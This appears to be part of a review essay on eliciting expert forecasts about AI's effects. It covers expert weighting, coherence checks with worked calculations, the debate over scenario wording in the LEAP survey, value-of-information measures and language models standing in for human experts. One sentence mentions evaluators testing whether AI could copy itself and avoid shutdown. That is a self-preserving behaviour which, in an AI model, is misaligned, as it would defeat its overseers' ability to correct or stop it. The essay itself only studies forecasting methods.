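The evidence on the accuracy of weighting experts by their performance on test questions comes from fields other than AI. Colson and Cooke (2017) reviewed 33 studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to evaluate the weighted forecasts. In 26 of the studies, the weighted forecasts did better than equally weighted ones on a measure that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. They did better because their ranges were narrower, while the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated. Bamber and colleagues used performance weighting in their study of ice sheets.

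Good test questions are hard to find for AI. A cybersecurity expert may know how many companies suffered a break-in last year but have no idea how much a language model helps attackers. Questions about the unpublished results of uplift trials would be better, because they test experts' judgement of a model's effect, but there are few such trials. Weighting experts by their accuracy on the laboratory trial alone might favour people who always guess low.

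### Ranges and coherence

A single best guess doesn't show how unsure an expert is. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. Experts can choose a range they understand and say they are, for instance, 70% sure of it. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, but nobody can yet check these particular ranges against results.

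Organisers can check immediately whether a person's answers are consistent. Karger and colleagues had each economist's unconditional forecast, their forecast for the rapid scenario and the probability they gave that scenario. These three answers imply a forecast for the case where the rapid scenario doesn't happen, and the answers are inconsistent if that forecast is impossible, as it sometimes is.

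Suppose Eva expects growth of 2.5% overall, with a standard deviation of 1 point. She gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and expects growth of 4% in it, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of the squared growth rate equals the variance plus the square of the mean.

- Overall, this is 1² + 2.5² = 7.25.
- In the rapid scenario, it is 2² + 4² = 20.
- In the other futures, it must be (7.25 − 0.30 × 20) / 0.70 = 1.79.
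- Her expected growth in those futures is (2.5 − 0.30 × 4) / 0.70 = 1.86%, and its square is 3.45.

The variance in the other futures would therefore be 1.79 − 3.45 = −1.66, but a variance can't be negative. Her overall range is too narrow for someone who thinks such an uncertain scenario is fairly likely. If she gave the rapid scenario only a 10% chance, the remaining variance would be 0.39 and her answers would be consistent.

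By this test, 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, depending on the question and the year. The rate tended to be lower for superforecasters and higher for the public.

Some of the economists may still have held coherent beliefs. For growth, the researchers fitted a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, to each economist's percentiles. Suppose Frank gives the rapid scenario an 8% chance and expects growth of 10% if it happens. His overall 90th percentile can still be 3.8%, since that leaves a 10% chance of higher growth, enough to include the 8% chance of the rapid scenario. If his 10th percentile is 1.2% and his median 2.5%, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 1 point and gives 10% growth almost no chance. The test would then find a negative variance, even though Frank's beliefs are coherent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the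 problem could lie in either the beliefs or the curve.

They also ran seven simpler checks on the medians and invited experts to revise any answers that looked odd. One check required the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest of the expert's forecasts for the three scenarios. If an expert failed this check and didn't revise, the researchers dropped that expert's answers to the question. Another check compared the overall forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts, but by the published formula it flagged only differences of more than five times the overall forecast. An economist who forecast 2.5% overall would have passed unless the scenarios averaged more than 15% or less than −10%.

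As well as checking the logic of answers, the researchers queried an answer if more than 85% of participants thought AI would push the figure in the other direction. This catches typing errors, but it may also make people with unusual views less willing to stand by them, even though the researchers told participants they didn't have to change their answers.

The coherence checks barely changed the economists' medians. For example, their median forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The checks had more effect on whose answers were included. The chart of growth forecasts includes 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, whom the researchers didn't ask to revise their answers. Coherent forecasts also aren't necessarily accurate, since someone who answers 2.5% to every question about growth is perfectly coherent.

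### The order and the choice of conditions

Some participants in the hacking workshop felt that the rising difficulty of the tasks pushed their estimates up. Someone who has just said 35% may feel they should give a higher number for a harder task, even if that task provides no more information about malware. The average did not rise every time, but everyone saw the tasks in the same order, so we can't tell how much of the increase from 28% to 58% was due to the order. With a larger panel, organisers could show half the experts the hardest task first, or give each expert only one task.

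The scenarios offered to respondents may also influence their answers. The LEAP panel had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow, 2025) argues that even the slow scenario, which included dishwasher-loading robots, was fast. No scenario described AI that had hardly improved since 2025, so respondents might have taken the slow one as a minimum and adjusted upwards.

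One of the survey's designers replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so stagnation would count as slow progress. He added that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that other LEAP questions allowed for less progress. Some people had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened. Another commenter, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, noted that respondents had put only 28% on the slow scenario, so they didn't seem to find it too ambitious.

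Yarrow answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question whether its wording affected the results, because nobody knows how people would have answered another version. Yarrow is right, and wording can change answers enormously. In an earlier survey of AI researchers, the median date for an AI that could do everything people do was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations". In another survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, and one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events. Neither survey tested the LEAP scenarios, but the institute says it is running experiments on wording within LEAP.

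The designer's defence works when forecasters are asked which scenario is likely, but less well when they are asked about effects. Karger and colleagues used the same three levels of progress. An economist forecasting growth "if progress is slow" has to average over a world in which AI has stalled and one in which it can do half of a freelancer's day-long jobs. With a separate scenario for stagnation, she would have known which to assume. Even if stagnation now seems unlikely, including it would have provided a useful baseline for measuring what AI adds.

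The discussion also uncovered a mistake in the institute's report. LEAP had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but the institute reported the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster who was certain that 60% of the panel would choose slow progress should answer 60% for that scenario, even though she had no doubt that it would win. One of the panel's forecasters admitted misdescribing the question. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

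### Conditions that would change minds

Experts' time is limited, so it would be better to ask them about conditions that matter to the answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find such conditions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee then assumed this event had happened and named a later one that would raise the probability again, and so on. These events form one branch of a tree of conditions.

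The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. From these answers one can calculate the value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens. Their measure can be understood through entropy, which expresses how unsure someone is about a yes-or-no question:

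H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and highest at 50%. If a person's forecasts are coherent, the value of learning S for a question about Y is

H(P(Y)) − [P(S) × H(P(Y|S)) + P(not S) × H(P(Y|not S))]

The economist in the first example gave a 60% chance that a model would score 90% on a programming benchmark. She put the chance of a large fall in programmers' jobs at 30% if it did, 10% if it didn't and 22% overall. The entropy of her forecast is now H(0.22) = 0.527. After she learns whether a model reached the score, it will be 0.60 × 0.611 + 0.40 × 0.325 = 0.497 on average. The value is the difference, 0.030, or about 6% of her current uncertainty. The table compares her with the colleague who had the same overall forecast, and with an invented third person who is almost sure that a model will reach the score.

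| | P(S) | P(Y given S) | P(Y given not S) | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 60% | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| Colleague | 20% | 70% | 10% | 27% |
| Third person | 95% | 22.6% | 10% | 0.5% |

The benchmark is a good condition to use in the colleague's forecast and almost useless in the third person's, even though all three people give Y a 22% chance. An organiser can learn this by asking three short questions before requesting a long forecast from anyone.

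McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions about events by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their most informative question overall, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond badly, removed 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

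These figures measure how much people expect to learn, not whether they are right. The eight forecasters spent at most a minute on each question. They also had to predict how they would change their minds, but the students in Zhao's experiments changed theirs much more when they learned a result than when they only supposed it. The researchers plan to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they expected to. The method is also slow, and interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that were too unlikely to be worth asking about.

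Even weeks of joint work may not settle a deep disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks to find questions that would bring them closer. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of their best questions was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could do dangerous things, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Progress in many ordinary AI abilities mattered less to them. If these groups are typical, a survey that asks people to assume a higher score on a general test will do little to explain why they disagree about catastrophe.

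### Learning from results

AI experts rarely find out soon whether their forecasts were right. Murray, Barrett and colleagues argue for numerical forecasts partly because they are easier to disprove than a forecast of a "significant" increase in damage.

It is still unclear whether such feedback makes forecasters better at predicting the effects of AI. Those who learned the results of the laboratory trial lowered their median estimate of the risk only slightly, and they have not yet forecast a second trial, which could show whether they improved. Collecting forecasts and the reasons for them before every new trial would help forecasters learn which step in their reasoning was wrong, as well as how far off they were.

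### Language models as simulated experts

A complete risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, which is partly why SaferAI has tried using a language model in place of experts. The language model first analyses a benchmark task and what a system could do if it were able to solve that task. It then takes the role of five cybersecurity experts in turn, such as someone whose job is to stage mock attacks on companies, and gives an estimate in each role. The researchers average the five estimates.

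Murray, Barrett and colleagues report that the estimates rose with the difficulty of the task and changed sensibly when the researchers described stronger attackers or defenders. Estimates based on the same systems' results on two different hacking benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These are checks on consistency, so a model could pass them all and still be badly wrong about crime.

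Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, went further by letting simulated experts read one another's reasons and revise their estimates. On quantities with known answers, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values. When they repeated the hacking workshop, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The model's estimates must therefore differ from the other group's by at least 11.6 points on average. Until someone knows which group was right, closeness to either doesn't show that the model is accurate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* had the same concern, and the report calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

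Five expert profiles given to one language model probably share many of its mistakes, whatever jobs the researchers assign them, because they share its training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* explains that combining forecasters helps when their errors differ, so a weaker forecaster can be more useful than a second strong one. Suppose one forecaster's typical error is 10 points. Averaging her forecasts with those of an exact copy leaves the error at 10. Averaging them with those of someone whose typical error is 12 points but unrelated to hers reduces it to √(10² + 12²) / 2, or about 7.8. Organisers could use several different models and weight them by their results on questions with known answers, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) proposes, using a method closely related to Cooke's.

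Language models may be more useful for supplementing people's answers than for replacing them. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested how well simulated participants reproduced the results of experiments on real ones. For experiments on individuals, the typical error was 0.224 with the model alone and 0.112 when the researchers corrected it with a quarter of the human data. Some of that improvement arises because the target was the result for all the human participants, including that quarter. A survey about future AI could similarly ask a few experts some of the questions and compare their answers with the model's to correct it, though the experts' errors would carry over into the corrected answers.
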